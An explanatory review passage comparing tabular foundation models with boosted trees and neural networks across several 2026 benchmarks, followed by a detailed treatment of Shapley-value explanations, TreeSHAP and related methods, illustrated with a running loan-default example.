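A model's Elo lead can grow even when its accuracy lead does not. TabPFN-3.5 led tuned and averaged CatBoost by 447 Elo points on the 36 smaller TabArena datasets and by 693 on the 15 datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. Yet its errors were about 10% lower than CatBoost's on the smaller datasets and 9% lower on the larger ones. This is probably because results on larger tables vary less from one split to another, so an advantage of the same size produces a win more often.

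Boosted trees still predict faster. CatBoost with default settings takes about 0.02 seconds to score 1,000 rows, and TabPFN-3.5 takes 0.44. But TabPFN-3.5 is now faster to train. Fitting it takes under two seconds per 1,000 rows, while the full search for settings takes about 22 minutes for CatBoost and 49 minutes for RealMLP.

Results were similar on TALENT, a separate collection of 300 datasets. Prior Labs left out 26 datasets that had been used to develop TabPFN-2 and TabICLv2. On the other 274, TabPFN-3.5 had an average rank of 2.95, TabPFN-3 of 4.48 and TabICLv2 of 5.35. On a wider set of 337 tables with up to a million training rows, TabPFN-3.5 beat CatBoost, the best non-foundation model there, 91% of the time. Prior Labs ran its own models but took the results for the trees and single-table networks from other researchers.

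### What if someone adds better columns?

TabArena gives each model the columns as published. Analysts in companies usually add more, a practice called feature engineering. For example, a lender might add a column that divides the requested loan by the applicant's income. A boosted-tree model needs only one split on that column, whereas it would have to approximate the ratio with a series of splits on the two original columns.

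Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPrep*, measured how much automatic feature engineering changes the standings. Their program creates three kinds of column:

- **Arithmetic combinations.** It divides, multiplies, subtracts and adds pairs of numerical columns. It starts with division, because models find ratios hardest to learn.
- **Information about categories.** It replaces a category with the average outcome of the training rows in that category. It does the same for combinations of categories, and it also compares numbers with the average for their category, such as an applicant's income with the average income in the same postcode.
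- **Numbers that behave like labels.** It rounds several columns, joins their values into one category and encodes that category by its average outcome. This can help with dates or map coordinates, where a particular value may matter more than whether it is high or low.

Averaging outcomes by category could leak a row's own outcome into its features, so the program calculates each average from other parts of the training data. In the loan table, A and C share postcode 1012. If they are in different parts, A's postcode is replaced by C's outcome, 40, and C's postcode by A's outcome, 10. These numbers are useless with only two loans, but hundreds of loans per postcode would give good estimates of local risk.

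With these columns, LightGBM and TabM came close to the foundation models of the time. TabPFN-2.5 improved too, and overtook the newer TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. On the 15 datasets with more than 10,000 training rows, LightGBM and TabM did better than TabPFN-2.5 when all three had the added columns. Models with added columns set a new best result on 24 of the 51 datasets, or on 19 if the comparison includes TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. Training took longer with the added columns, about six times as long for a typical LightGBM model.

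Part of the foundation models' lead on TabArena is therefore a lead over trees trained without feature engineering. A bank whose analysts have refined their columns for years should expect a smaller gain from switching to a foundation model. How much smaller is unclear, because Tschalzev and colleagues finished their study before TabPFN-3.5 was released. They found that TabPFN-2.5 could not reliably learn from columns with many categories, and Prior Labs has since changed the cell encoding and the synthetic training tables to handle them.

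### Later rows, new groups and large tables

Many prediction tasks use data that are not independent and identically distributed (IID). Randomly splitting time-ordered records into training and test sets causes temporal leakage, in which a model uses patterns from a period that would still be in the future at the time of prediction. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues drew attention to this problem with TabReD, a collection of eight large industrial datasets. Erickson and colleagues cite TabReD as evidence that earlier benchmarks treated non-IID data inappropriately, and none of its eight datasets met the criteria for TabArena.

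A random split can also leak information when it puts rows from the same group in both the training and test sets. *Musk*, a table of molecules, contains several rows for the same molecule in different shapes. When *Beyond IID* split it at random, almost every model had zero error. The task became difficult when all the rows for a molecule stayed on the same side of the split.

BeyondArena, the benchmark that *Beyond IID* introduced, keeps such tasks and splits them appropriately. Its 142 datasets divide as follows:

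| Task type | Datasets | With more than 100,000 training rows |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 103 | 6 |
| Temporal | 21 | 12 |
| Grouped | 18 | 4 |

The main comparison has 11 models: a linear model, two kinds of random forest, the three main boosted-tree models, RealMLP, TabM, and the foundation models TabDPT, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. The foundation models ran with default settings and no fine-tuning. The others each ran with 25 random configurations, far fewer than on TabArena, and the predictions from those configurations could be averaged.

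*Beyond IID* changed its conclusions between the first version and the revision. In June 2026 its abstract stated that trees and single-table networks "still dominate on non-IID, large, and high-dimensional datasets". By November the abstract described foundation models as competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, and the older models as dominant only "on grouped or large data". It no longer included temporal or very wide tables among those where the older models dominate.

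An analysis in the November version supports the narrower claim. Of the temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Wide tables and tables with many categories are also much more likely to be large. A foundation model that does poorly on large tables will therefore seem to do poorly on temporal, wide and many-category tables too. The researchers used a linear model to predict the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from the dataset's size, width, task type and kinds of column. The only statistically significant predictors were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. Only nine temporal datasets were below the size limit, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of time.

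TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT could not run on the 22 largest datasets, so the leaderboard used a random forest's scores in their place. This is reasonable for ranking models as all-purpose tools, since someone whose model will not run has to use another, but it is a poor guide to how accurate a model is where it does run. Two further comparisons avoided the substituted scores. On the 120 smaller datasets, where no scores were substituted, the foundation models caught up on several of the kinds of table where they had trailed. On the 22 large ones, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 ran without substitutes and still fell far behind, so the weakness on large tables is real, at least for those versions.

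One of the large datasets is close to the lender's problem. It contains about 1.25 million rows on American Express customers, grouped by customer. The neural network TabM and the boosted-tree model LightGBM were practically tied, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.945 after tuning. The foundation model TabICLv2 reached 0.937, slightly less than a linear model's 0.939.

Foundation models significantly outperformed all other models on half of the 142 datasets, at least matched the best other model on another 20%, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. Average scores hide this variation. *Amazon employee access*, for instance, is an IID table of about 33,000 rows whose nine columns are mostly codes for people, roles and departments. CatBoost had an error of 0.118 there, RealMLP 0.130, TabICLv2 0.145 and TabPFN-2.6 0.152. CatBoost was designed for categorical columns, and the other two boosted-tree models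 did no better than 0.141, so even this dataset doesn't show that boosted trees in general are best on categorical data.

BeyondArena also tests whether TabArena's results hold on other tables. It includes 49 of TabArena's datasets and another 20 that TabArena's rules on size and task type would have allowed. The foundation models dominated the 49, but RealMLP beat them on the 20. *Beyond IID* attributes this to the added tables tending to be larger and wider and to have more categories. Developers may also have gradually fitted their models to TabArena's datasets, since they can see their scores while improving a model. Both explanations could be true, and either would make TabArena's margins too optimistic for a new table.

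TabPFN-3.5 came out after these experiments. When Prior Labs ran it on BeyondArena, it ranked first overall and improved on TabPFN-3 for every kind of table. Tuned and averaged MLPs still did best on the grouped, temporal and large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older models on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. Where foundation models lose, the winner is often another neural network, so a poor result from TabPFN does not necessarily mean that trees will do better. A lender with millions of loans therefore has good reason to try TabM or RealMLP alongside LightGBM.

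The ranking on grouped data depends on the disputed choice of whether to keep the column that identifies each group. If outcomes vary within a group, BeyondArena deletes this column so that models do not overfit to it. Prior Labs restored it for its own models. On grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, restoring the column raised TabPFN-3.5 from 1240 to 1288 Elo and from sixth place to first. With large tables included, the model moved from ninth to fourth. Knowing which training rows come from the same hospital, for example, might help a network discount patterns that hold only there.

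The company argues that tuned models already learn about groups indirectly. Their validation splits keep groups apart, so tuning favours settings that carry over to new groups, and an in-context learner has no such step. That is a fair point, and *Beyond IID* had itself found that its treatment of groups put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. Prior Labs also gave the column to the other models, and only TabFM benefited besides its own. But it tested them only with default settings, so a tuned network might have gained as well. There are only 14 grouped datasets of this size, and a lead that depends on one column is best treated as a tie.

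### Thousands of datasets, and a specialised collection

A possible objection to TabArena and BeyondArena is that careful selection leaves few datasets and gives the curators a good deal of influence. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, went to the other extreme. They collected 8,558 datasets from three public repositories, had a language model identify each one's task and target column, and removed duplicates and tables that were too easy or too hard. This left 3,030. On the 1,815 that were small enough for TabPFN version 2, they recorded which family had the best model:

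| Family | Models tested | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3 | 31.6% |
| Single-table networks | 4 | 33.9% |
| TabPFN version 2 | 1 | 34.5% |

Jiang and colleagues concluded that there is no dominant winner in a three-way tie between trees, networks and the foundation model TabPFN. However, they chose the best model in each family by its test score, which favours families with more entries, and TabPFN was the only entry in its family. If all eight models had been equally good, the trees would have been expected to win on 37.5% of the datasets, the networks on 50% and TabPFN on 12.5%. TabPFN won nearly three times as often as that and had the best average rank.

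Other features of the study make its results hard to apply to current models. Every model ran with default settings, and the boosted trees had only 100 rounds. Each dataset had a single split, with 80% of the rows for training, so some of the close results were due to chance. The split was random even if the rows had a time order, and nobody checked the datasets by hand as Erickson and colleagues had done. TabPFN version 2 is also several versions old. No model family came close to winning on every dataset, so the study is better evidence that the best model varies by dataset than it is about which model to use at the end of 2026.

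Its size does make it useful for comparing the kinds of table on which each family won. These are averages over the datasets won by each:

| Property of the datasets | Boosted trees | Single-table networks | TabPFN version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 6,144 | 8,260 | 2,773 |
| Rows per column | 350 | 399 | 166 |
| Share of categorical columns | 44% | 57% | 37% |
| Skewness of the features | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
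| Skewness of numerical targets | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The differences in the number of rows and the share of categorical columns are statistically significant for every pair of families. Trees won on tables with more skewed features, as McElfresh and colleagues also found. Target skew differs significantly between the tables won by networks and those won by TabPFN, but the tables won by trees do not differ significantly from either group. The average number of columns, between 36 and 40 for each family, did not differ significantly.

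Medicine and biology need separate treatment because their tables are often extremely wide. A study may measure 20,000 genes in 200 patients. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 such datasets, including health records, drug discovery and genetics. It was published in November 2026, but the newest TabPFN it tested was version 2.5. At least one foundation model ranked in the top five on 88 of the datasets, at least one tree-based model on 57, and at least one single-table network on 48.

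TabICLv2 had the best mean rank, 8.0 out of 21, compared with 8.2 for TabM, 9.1 for CatBoost and 10.0 for LightGBM. No difference between any two of the top ten models was statistically significant. The winner also depended on the measure, with TabDPT leading by normalised score and a version of TabPFN-2.5 by Elo.

Simple models did well on the widest tables. The foundation models' lead over linear models and other simple baselines shrank as the number of columns per patient grew. Averaged over all 94 datasets, a linear model with a penalty on large weights had a normalised score of 0.760, practically the same as LightGBM's 0.761. When a table has far more columns than rows, there is rarely enough data to fit a complicated model reliably.

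As on BeyondArena, some foundation models could not complete every dataset. TabPFN-2.5 produced results on 83 of the 94. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues filled the gaps in the Elo ranking with scores from an untuned random forest, then repeated the ranking on the 79 datasets that every model had completed. The same nine models led both times, so the substitute scores did not determine which models came out ahead. The foundation models were also slow at prediction. On a typical dataset, TabICLv2 took 24 seconds per 1,000 rows, while LightGBM took 0.02 seconds.

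### Why studies disagree about size and categories

McElfresh and colleagues found that larger tables favoured boosted trees over networks. Several later results point the other way:

| Source | Size of the tables | Who gained on larger tables |
|---|---|---|
| McElfresh and colleagues | 32 to about a million rows | Boosted trees |
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to about 10,000 rows | Single-table networks |
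| Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues | Up to about 226,000 rows | Single-table networks |
| Prior Labs, on TabArena | Up to 100,000 training rows | Foundation models, by Elo |
| *Beyond IID* | 100 to over a million rows | Single-table networks and boosted trees |

The studies conflict partly because they define "large" differently. A table of 8,000 rows is large in OmniTabBench and small in BeyondArena. The models have also changed. McElfresh and colleagues tested neither RealMLP nor TabM. TabPFN version 2 was built for small tables, so it is unsurprising that its wins in OmniTabBench were on them. Since then, each generation of foundation models has kept up on larger tables than the one before. The 100,000-row limit applies to the models of 2026 and is unlikely to be permanent.

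The studies conflict on categorical columns too. In the 2022 benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues, the trees' lead was larger on tables that included categorical columns. In OmniTabBench, networks had the advantage on tables with the highest share of them. One reason is that the two studies defined categorical columns differently. Jiang and colleagues converted most numerical columns with fewer than 20 distinct values into categories. The lender's count of missed payments would be categorical in their study, although its values have a natural order. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed categorical columns with more than 20 values, so neither result is much evidence about postcodes.

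The number of categories in a column may matter more than the number of categorical columns. In *TabPrep*'s experiments, LightGBM and TabPFN-2.5 handled columns with many categories poorly. TabM did well when these columns were important, but could overfit when they were not. CatBoost could learn effects that depend on a combination of categories. Each model has its own way of turning categories into numbers, so the individual model is more informative here than its family.

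### Who runs the benchmarks

The people who benchmark tabular models often build them too. Of the four TabArena maintainers listed in *Beyond IID*, Erickson, Purucker and Tschalzev are also listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, and Holzmüller helped create RealMLP and TabICLv2. Prior Labs also produced the September standings and the BeyondArena results for TabPFN-3.5. Four of the researchers behind TabBioMed helped develop iLTM, a foundation model that came first in their comparison on classification tables with many rows and columns.

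TabArena, BeyondArena and TabBioMed disclose their authors' interests, and their code and datasets are public, so outsiders can repeat the tests. People who build a model also know how to run it properly, which matters because poor implementations have often decided results in this field. The group behind TabArena later published BeyondArena, in which its own foundation models lost on large and grouped data, so deliberate favouritism seems unlikely.

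Maintainers could still influence the rankings in subtler ways, because they decide which datasets count as representative, how long a model may run and what happens to group identifiers. Each choice can move a model by several places. OmniTabBench and TabBioMed, which come from other research groups, independently support the broad result that foundation models lead on average, although by a smaller margin. Neither tested TabPFN-3.5, the newest model, so the size of its lead has no independent support.

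For someone with a particular table, the evidence up to late 2026 suggests these starting points:

| Kind of table | Likely winner | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IID, up to 100,000 rows | A recent foundation model | Strong: TabArena, BeyondArena and TALENT agree, though the size of the lead comes from a developer |
| The same, with carefully engineered columns | Unclear; LightGBM or TabM may match a foundation model | Moderate, but older than TabPFN-3.5 |
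| Columns with a great many categories | CatBoost, a tuned network or TabPFN-3.5 | Weak: results depend on how each model encodes categories |
| Temporal, up to 100,000 rows | Near-tie between TabPFN-3.5 and the best tuned models | Weak: nine datasets |
| Grouped, up to 100,000 rows | Near-tie between TabPFN-3.5 and the best tuned models | Weak: 14 datasets, and sensitive to the group identifier |
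| More than 100,000 training rows | A tuned and averaged MLP, often with boosted trees close behind | Moderate: 22 datasets, over half of them temporal |
| Biomedical, with far more columns than rows | No clear winner; simple linear models are competitive | Moderate: one broad benchmark without the newest models |

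## How is a prediction explained, and is it easier for trees?

A single short tree is transparent. The 2023 review *Decision trees* notes that each prediction from such a tree comes with a readable rule, such as "high risk, because this applicant missed more than one payment and earns less than 36". In a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth ten, each prediction is the sum of 1,000 leaf values, and finding those leaves takes up to 10,000 comparisons. Each comparison is easy to check, but there are too many for a person to follow. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) calls a list of decision paths "unhelpful" for ensembles of many trees.

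A boosted-tree model is opaque, and so is a neural network with millions of weights, so a lender who replaces boosted trees with TabPFN moves from one opaque model to another. With either, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. The most common kind divides the prediction among the columns. Trees have a computational advantage here, because for some versions of this calculation a computer can quickly find the exact answer for trees but can usually only estimate it for networks.

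### Dividing a prediction among columns

Suppose a model uses two columns and gives applicant D a 0.50 probability of default. With less information about D, its prediction would be different:

| Known about D | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Missed payments | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Together the two columns raise the prediction by 0.30, but each column's share depends on which is revealed first. Missed payments add 0.10 if they come first and 0.25 if they come second, while income adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second. A column's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is 0.175 for missed payments and 0.125 for income.

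For n columns, the Shapley value of column i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of columns that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of columns in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those columns are known. The fraction is the share of column orderings in which exactly the columns in S come before i. With two columns, both fractions are 1/2. With three, they are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single column and 1/3 for the pair.

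Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game. He proved that it is the only one to meet four conditions, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, apply to columns:

- The contributions add up to the whole change in the prediction.
- Two columns that always make the same difference get the same credit.
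- A column that never makes a difference gets none.
- If a model is a sum of smaller models, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

The last condition matters most for boosted trees, because it lets a computer calculate an explanation for each tree separately and add up the results. The usual name for this method in machine learning is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

A simpler method for trees, known as Saabas, follows the row's path and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed why this fails even for tiny trees. Their first tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. It splits on fever first. The second tree adds 10 points for any cough, and it splits on cough first. If all four combinations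 of symptoms are equally common, a patient with both gets these contributions:

| | First tree: fever | First tree: cough | Second tree: fever | Second tree: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, but its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25. This happens only because its split moved to the top. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in the first tree, the most common answer was equal shares. A readable path therefore gives a correct rule for the prediction but is a poor guide to how much each column mattered.

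### What does it mean for a column to be absent?

The formula needs a prediction for D without income, but most models require a value in every cell. Some accept blanks but treat a blank as information in itself. XGBoost, for example, may predict a higher risk because income is blank. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three common ways to fill in the missing value.

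The one-unit network from the first section shows how they differ. It predicts 20 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × income), which gives 34.4 for applicant C, who missed four payments and earns 28. With C's missed payments absent, the prediction depends on the method:

| Version | What replaces the four missed payments | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed reference value, here the average of 1.67 | 22.7 |
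| Interventional | The values of A, B and C in turn (0, 1 and 4), averaging the three predictions | 24.8 |
| Conditional | Only values from borrowers with C's income, here C's own 4 | 34.4 |

The interventional version ignores dependence between columns, so it can create applicants who are unlikely to exist. The conditional version accounts for this dependence but requires estimating it, because few borrowers have exactly the same income. The two versions give the same answer if the columns are independent, but usually not if they are correlated. A Shapley value is therefore incomplete without a definition of what it means for a column to be absent.

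### How TreeSHAP works

Lundberg and colleagues developed the TreeSHAP algorithm for trees. Suppose the predictions for D above came from a tree grown on 1,200 loans. Its first split separates the 300 borrowers with more than 1.5 missed payments from the other 900. A second split divides those 300 into two equal groups by income. D missed two payments and earns 35, so D falls in the riskiest leaf.

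To predict with some columns absent, the algorithm walks down the tree. At a split on a known column, it follows D's branch. At a split on an absent column, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. These are the weights that each leaf receives:

| Leaf | Default rate | Nothing known | Missed payments known | Income known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
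| More than 1.5 missed, income below 36 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| More than 1.5 missed, income of 36 or more | 0.10 | 12.5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| At most 1.5 missed | 0.167 | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

There are only four cases to work through with two columns, but about 10³⁰ with 100. TreeSHAP avoids listing them because a leaf's weight depends only on the columns along its path, and a path of depth ten has at most ten. The factorials in the formula depend only on how many columns are known, not on which ones. The algorithm can therefore go down the tree once, keeping a running total for each number of known columns. At each leaf, it works out how much the weight depends on each column on the path and multiplies the result by the leaf's value.

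Tree SHAP's running time grows as TLD² for T trees with up to L leaves and a maximum depth of D. Computing Shapley values directly takes time that grows as TL2^M for M columns. Lundberg and colleagues used Tree SHAP to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 columns in 0.08 seconds.

The same approach can separate joint effects from individual ones. In the example, missed payments alone add 0.10 and income alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.30. The extra 0.15 is an interaction. The Shapley value hides it by splitting it equally between the two columns, but SHAP interaction values report it separately. Computing these values for every pair of columns multiplies the running time by roughly the number of columns.

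### Exact, but for which question?

TreeSHAP is exact for the weights in the table above, but those weights match neither the conditional nor the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls this default "path-dependent". Suppose 400 of the 1,200 borrowers earn less than 36, and 150 of those have more than 1.5 missed payments. Treating each column as two groups gives:

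| | TreeSHAP's default | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with missed payments known | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Prediction with income known | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Contribution of missed payments | 0.175 | 0.154 | 0.142 |
| Contribution of income | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.158 |

When only income is known, the default version sends 25% of D's weight to the branch with more missed payments, because 25% of all borrowers are in that branch. The conditional version sends 37.5%, the share among low earners. In this example, the choice of version changes which column contributes most.

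TreeSHAP can also compute the interventional version exactly if the user supplies background rows to stand in for absent values. Its running time is then proportional to the number of trees, leaves and background rows. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background rows in their experiments.

The conditional version is much harder to compute. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that computing it exactly from the rows of a dataset is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult puzzle, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. The proof applies even to a model that returns the value of one column, so no small correction could make TreeSHAP compute this version.

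The second limit is that TreeSHAP usually explains a classifier's output in log-odds rather than as a probability, because the contributions of the trees in a boosted classifier add up for its raw score but not for its probability. In log-odds, a contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default. Lundberg and colleagues offer an approximation for probabilities and other transformed outputs. A lender that has to explain a refusal also has to account for the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or no.

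### Why other models are harder

The results on difficulty show that being easy to compute is different from being easy to understand. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, if the columns are independent, finding the Shapley values is exactly as hard as finding the model's average prediction. This average is simple to find for a tree. Each row lands in one leaf, so a computer can multiply each leaf's value by the chance of reaching it and add the results.

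For logistic regression, the same problem is #P-hard if the output is a probability, even though people have long regarded the model as one of the easiest to read. The model computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the columns, and passes it through a curve to get the probability. Dividing the score among the columns is trivial. For neural networks with similar curves inside their units, the problem is at least as hard as it is for logistic regression.

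Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to all three definitions of absence. For data in the form of a finite table, the combined results are:

| Model and output | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, or the score of a sum of trees | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Class chosen by an ensemble of trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

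("Fast" means the time grows as a power of the problem's size, and "hard" means no such method is likely to exist.) Trees therefore have an advantage for scores under two of the three definitions, but not when the question is which class the ensemble chose.

These are worst-case results about exact answers, and they matter less for tables with few columns. Ten columns have 1,024 subsets. Filling in the columns missing from each subset with values from 100 background rows takes about 100,000 predictions, which an ordinary MLP can make quickly.

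For wider tables, KernelSHAP estimates the values for any model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) describes how it samples subsets of columns, fills in the absent columns from random training rows and averages the predictions. KernelSHAP then fits a linear model that predicts these averages from which columns were present, and the linear model's coefficients are the estimated contributions. The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. With ten columns, a subset of one counts 70 times as much as a subset of five.

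The loan example shows why a linear fit can work. The contributions must sum to 0.30, and each one added to the starting 0.20 must come as close as possible to its single-column prediction. Matching those predictions exactly would take 0.10 for missed payments and 0.05 for income, which leaves 0.15 to share. Adding 0.075 to each gives the smallest squared error, so the contributions are again 0.175 and 0.125. The fit reproduces the Shapley values exactly when it includes every subset, but with a sample of subsets it only approximates them, and a second run can give different numbers.

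Reducing that variation can take a lot of computation. On a kidney disease dataset with 333 columns, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for stable contributions and over three years for interactions. Faster approximations exist for networks, such as DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backward through the layers, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a heuristic for complex architectures.

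### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model can take more computation to explain than an ordinary network because, without a cache, it must reprocess the training rows for every batch of predictions. Prior Labs reports that caching makes computing SHAP values up to 120 times faster for TabPFN-3. With 200,000 training rows and 500 columns, explaining one prediction takes 1.08 seconds.

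The 120-fold figure compares TabPFN-3 with and without the cache, so it does not show that TabPFN-3 is as fast as TreeSHAP. The results are also estimates from sampled subsets. A second per applicant is still fast enough for a lender that has to explain individual refusals, but explaining a million customers at that rate would take about 12 days on one machine.

Another approach is to build the explanation into the network, as Sena and Azevedo (2026) did with ShapPFN in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*. ShapPFN's output, before conversion to a probability, is a base value plus one contribution for each column. A network could divide the same total among the columns in many ways, so this form alone does not make the contributions Shapley values. During pretraining, Sena and Azevedo therefore hid random subsets of columns, filled them with values from other rows, and penalised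 the network if its contributions did not add up to the resulting prediction. This trains the network towards the interventional version of Shapley values.

They compared ShapPFN's contributions with those from KernelSHAP on 14 datasets with few columns, explaining 50 rows of each:

| | ShapPFN | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 50 rows | 0.06 seconds | 610 seconds |
| Range across datasets | 0.03 to 0.19 seconds | 3.5 seconds to 67 minutes |

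A few slow datasets dominate KernelSHAP's average, and the typical speed-up was about 1,400 times. The contributions agreed closely, with an R² of 0.963 (1 would be perfect). Without the penalty, the same architecture reached only 0.179, so the agreement came from training with the penalty rather than from the additive form alone. Sena and Azevedo could not check wider tables because KernelSHAP was too slow.

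ShapPFN had an average AUROC of 0.848 on a broader set of classification datasets, the same as a small version of TabPFN trained in the same way but without explanations. Adding explanations therefore did not reduce accuracy at this modest scale. A random forest scored 0.851 and TabPFN version 2 scored 0.872. During tuning, giving the explanation penalty ten times as much weight lowered the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.798, so there can be a trade-off between accuracy and explanations. Nobody has yet shown that a model as accurate as TabPFN-3.5 could produce explanations this way without losing accuracy.

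### Dropping a column and predicting again

With in-context learning, one can also make a column absent by deleting it from both the labelled rows and the new row, then running the same network again. Doing this with boosted trees would require training a new model for every subset of columns, but a tabular foundation model requires one pass per subset. Rundel and colleagues used this method to compute Shapley values for TabPFN without filling in any absent cells.

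They also used it for a simpler measure, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which is the error without a column minus the error with all columns. LOCO measures whether a column holds information that the others lack, not how much a given model relies on it. In the loan table, income and missed payments each separate C from A and B. If either column were removed, a tree could still fit the training rows just as well, so LOCO computed on training error is zero for both, even though a tree that splits on missed payments depends entirely on that column.

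LOCO can help a lender decide which data to collect, such as whether a credit check is worth paying for, but it explains poorly why the current model turned D down. Shapley values computed by dropping columns have the same limitation. They describe how predictions would change if the lender had never recorded certain columns, so they combine the behaviour of many fitted predictors, only one of which made the decision.

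Rundel and colleagues found that dropping columns was almost always more accurate than filling them in for the same amount of computation. However, they defined the correct Shapley values by refitting on each subset, so part of the fill-in method's measured error came from estimating a different quantity. The test also used only three datasets, each with six columns and 256 training rows.

The saving depends on how many rows need explaining. For n training rows, q rows to explain, M subsets and L fill-in rows, the costs grow as

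filling in: n² + nqML
dropping: (n² + nq)M.

With 1,000 training rows, 100 subsets of columns and ten fill-in rows, explaining 1,000 predictions by dropping columns takes a fifth as much computation as filling them in. For a single prediction, dropping columns takes 50 times as much, because the network has to process the training rows again for every subset. A lender explaining one refusal would be better off filling in the columns.

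The same approach works for rows. Deleting one past borrower and predicting again shows how much that borrower affected the result, without retraining. A more thorough version, which averages over many subsets of rows, took Rundel and colleagues nearly 10,000 passes.

Foundation models can also help explain other models, including trees. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to estimate conditional Shapley values, the version that TreeSHAP cannot compute. For each subset of columns, TabPFN predicted the other model's output from those columns alone. This gives the average output among similar rows, as the conditional version requires. On an eight-column shellfish dataset, it beat the previous best method by 3.3% and took four minutes on a graphics processor instead of about 12 hours on an ordinary one.

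TabPFN did less well when the model to explain was itself made of trees. For a random forest that predicted wine quality, its error was about twice that of a method that made its estimates with random forests (0.129 at best against 0.071). Conditional explanations are also slow for boosted trees. For a CatBoost model with 14 columns, explaining the predictions for 162 people took about 11 hours, or nearly three days with TabPFN's usual averaging.

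### Explaining a model without access to it

An applicant or a regulator may have a lender's past decisions but no way to run its model. ExplainerPFN (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction using only a table of inputs and the model's predictions for them. Fonseca and Stoyanovich adapted TabPFN's pretraining method. For each synthetic table, they trained a small neural network, computed its Shapley values and trained ExplainerPFN to predict them. Although ExplainerPFN was given no real explanations during pretraining, it did about as well on test data as methods given two to ten correct explanations.

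But identical predictions can have different explanations. In the loan table, a tree that splits on missed payments and one that splits on income make the same predictions for A, B and C. Shapley values attribute the first tree's predictions entirely to missed payments and the second's entirely to income. No method can identify which tree the lender used from those three predictions alone.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge this and describe their explanations as "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". ExplainerPFN gives the average explanation across the models its training makes plausible. Those models were all small neural networks, so its explanations may fit a lender's boosted trees less well. It could help a regulator decide which lenders to examine, but its output is not guaranteed to be faithful to the model that made the decision, so it would be weak evidence that a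 particular lender had used, say, postcode to reject someone.

### Do attention weights count as explanations?

TabNet uses attention weights to select columns, so the weights show which columns the network drew its input from, but not necessarily how important each column was.

The weights that a network gives to its input columns don't show how much each column affected the prediction. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and missed payments 0.1, but the network multiplies these weights by 0.01 for income and 1 for missed payments. Income then contributes 0.009 and missed payments 0.1, so the column with the smaller weight contributes about 11 times as much. The weights also don't show whether a column raised or lowered the risk, and later layers can amplify, cancel or reverse its effect.

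The case is stronger for TabPFN-3's classifier, whose last step averages the known outcomes of the training rows, using attention weights. If past defaulters receive 60% of the weight, the estimated probability of default is 0.6, before any later adjustment or averaging with other copies of the network. Because the prediction is calculated from these weights, a lender could use them to list the past borrowers who counted most in D's case.

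However, by that point earlier layers have condensed each borrower into a list of numbers and mixed in information from other borrowers. The list of influential borrowers would show whose outcomes the network averaged, but not why the network treated them as similar to D. Attention weights are therefore best used as clues, which one can test by changing D's income or removing a past borrower and checking whether the prediction changes.

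## When does a correct explanation still mislead?

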